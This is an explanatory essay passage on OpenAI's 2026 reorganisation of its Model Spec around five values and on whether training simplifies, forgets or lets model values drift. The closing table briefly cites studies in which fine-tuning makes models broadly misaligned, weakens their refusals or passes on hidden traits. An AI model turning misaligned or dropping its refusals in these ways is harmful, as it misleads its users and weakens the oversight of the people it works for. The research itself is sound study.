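Designers may have their own reasons to state values more simply. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of the detailed style guidance and added other material, including a section on how a model should use context to understand what people want.

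The reason given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This resembles Ngo's case for broad principles, which can answer questions that a list of rules leaves open. Saving space would have been a poor reason, since even a long document takes up a negligible share of a large model's capacity.

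The revision may not have simplified the intended values much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar philosophically and in practice. If a model would make the same choices under either version, the five values faithfully restate the old guidance, and only the retired rules are lost.

Rewriting the document doesn't by itself change the models either. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, OpenAI said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new ways to train them on the principles. If training naturally turned detailed rules into the principles behind them, getting the models to reflect those principles should have been easier.

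### Telling the explanations apart

Simplification, forgetting and drift predict different patterns, although some results fit more than one.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Exceptions and long lists disappear first, and a shorter value takes their place wherever it applies | A general rule displaces memorised answers; general misalignment is easier to train than narrow misalignment | Harmful answers cluster around questions like the training data; GPT-4o values lives differently by country |
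| Forgetting | Values weaken when training stops exercising them, whether they are simple or complicated | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals; networks lose a general rule when too few examples remain | Harmful answers change a model far more than good answers to the same questions |
| Drift | Values shift in directions that have little to do with their length, and new ones can appear | A model picks up a liking for owls; models with the same rate of misalignment misbehave in different ways | Training reaches the general version of misalignment more easily than the narrow one |
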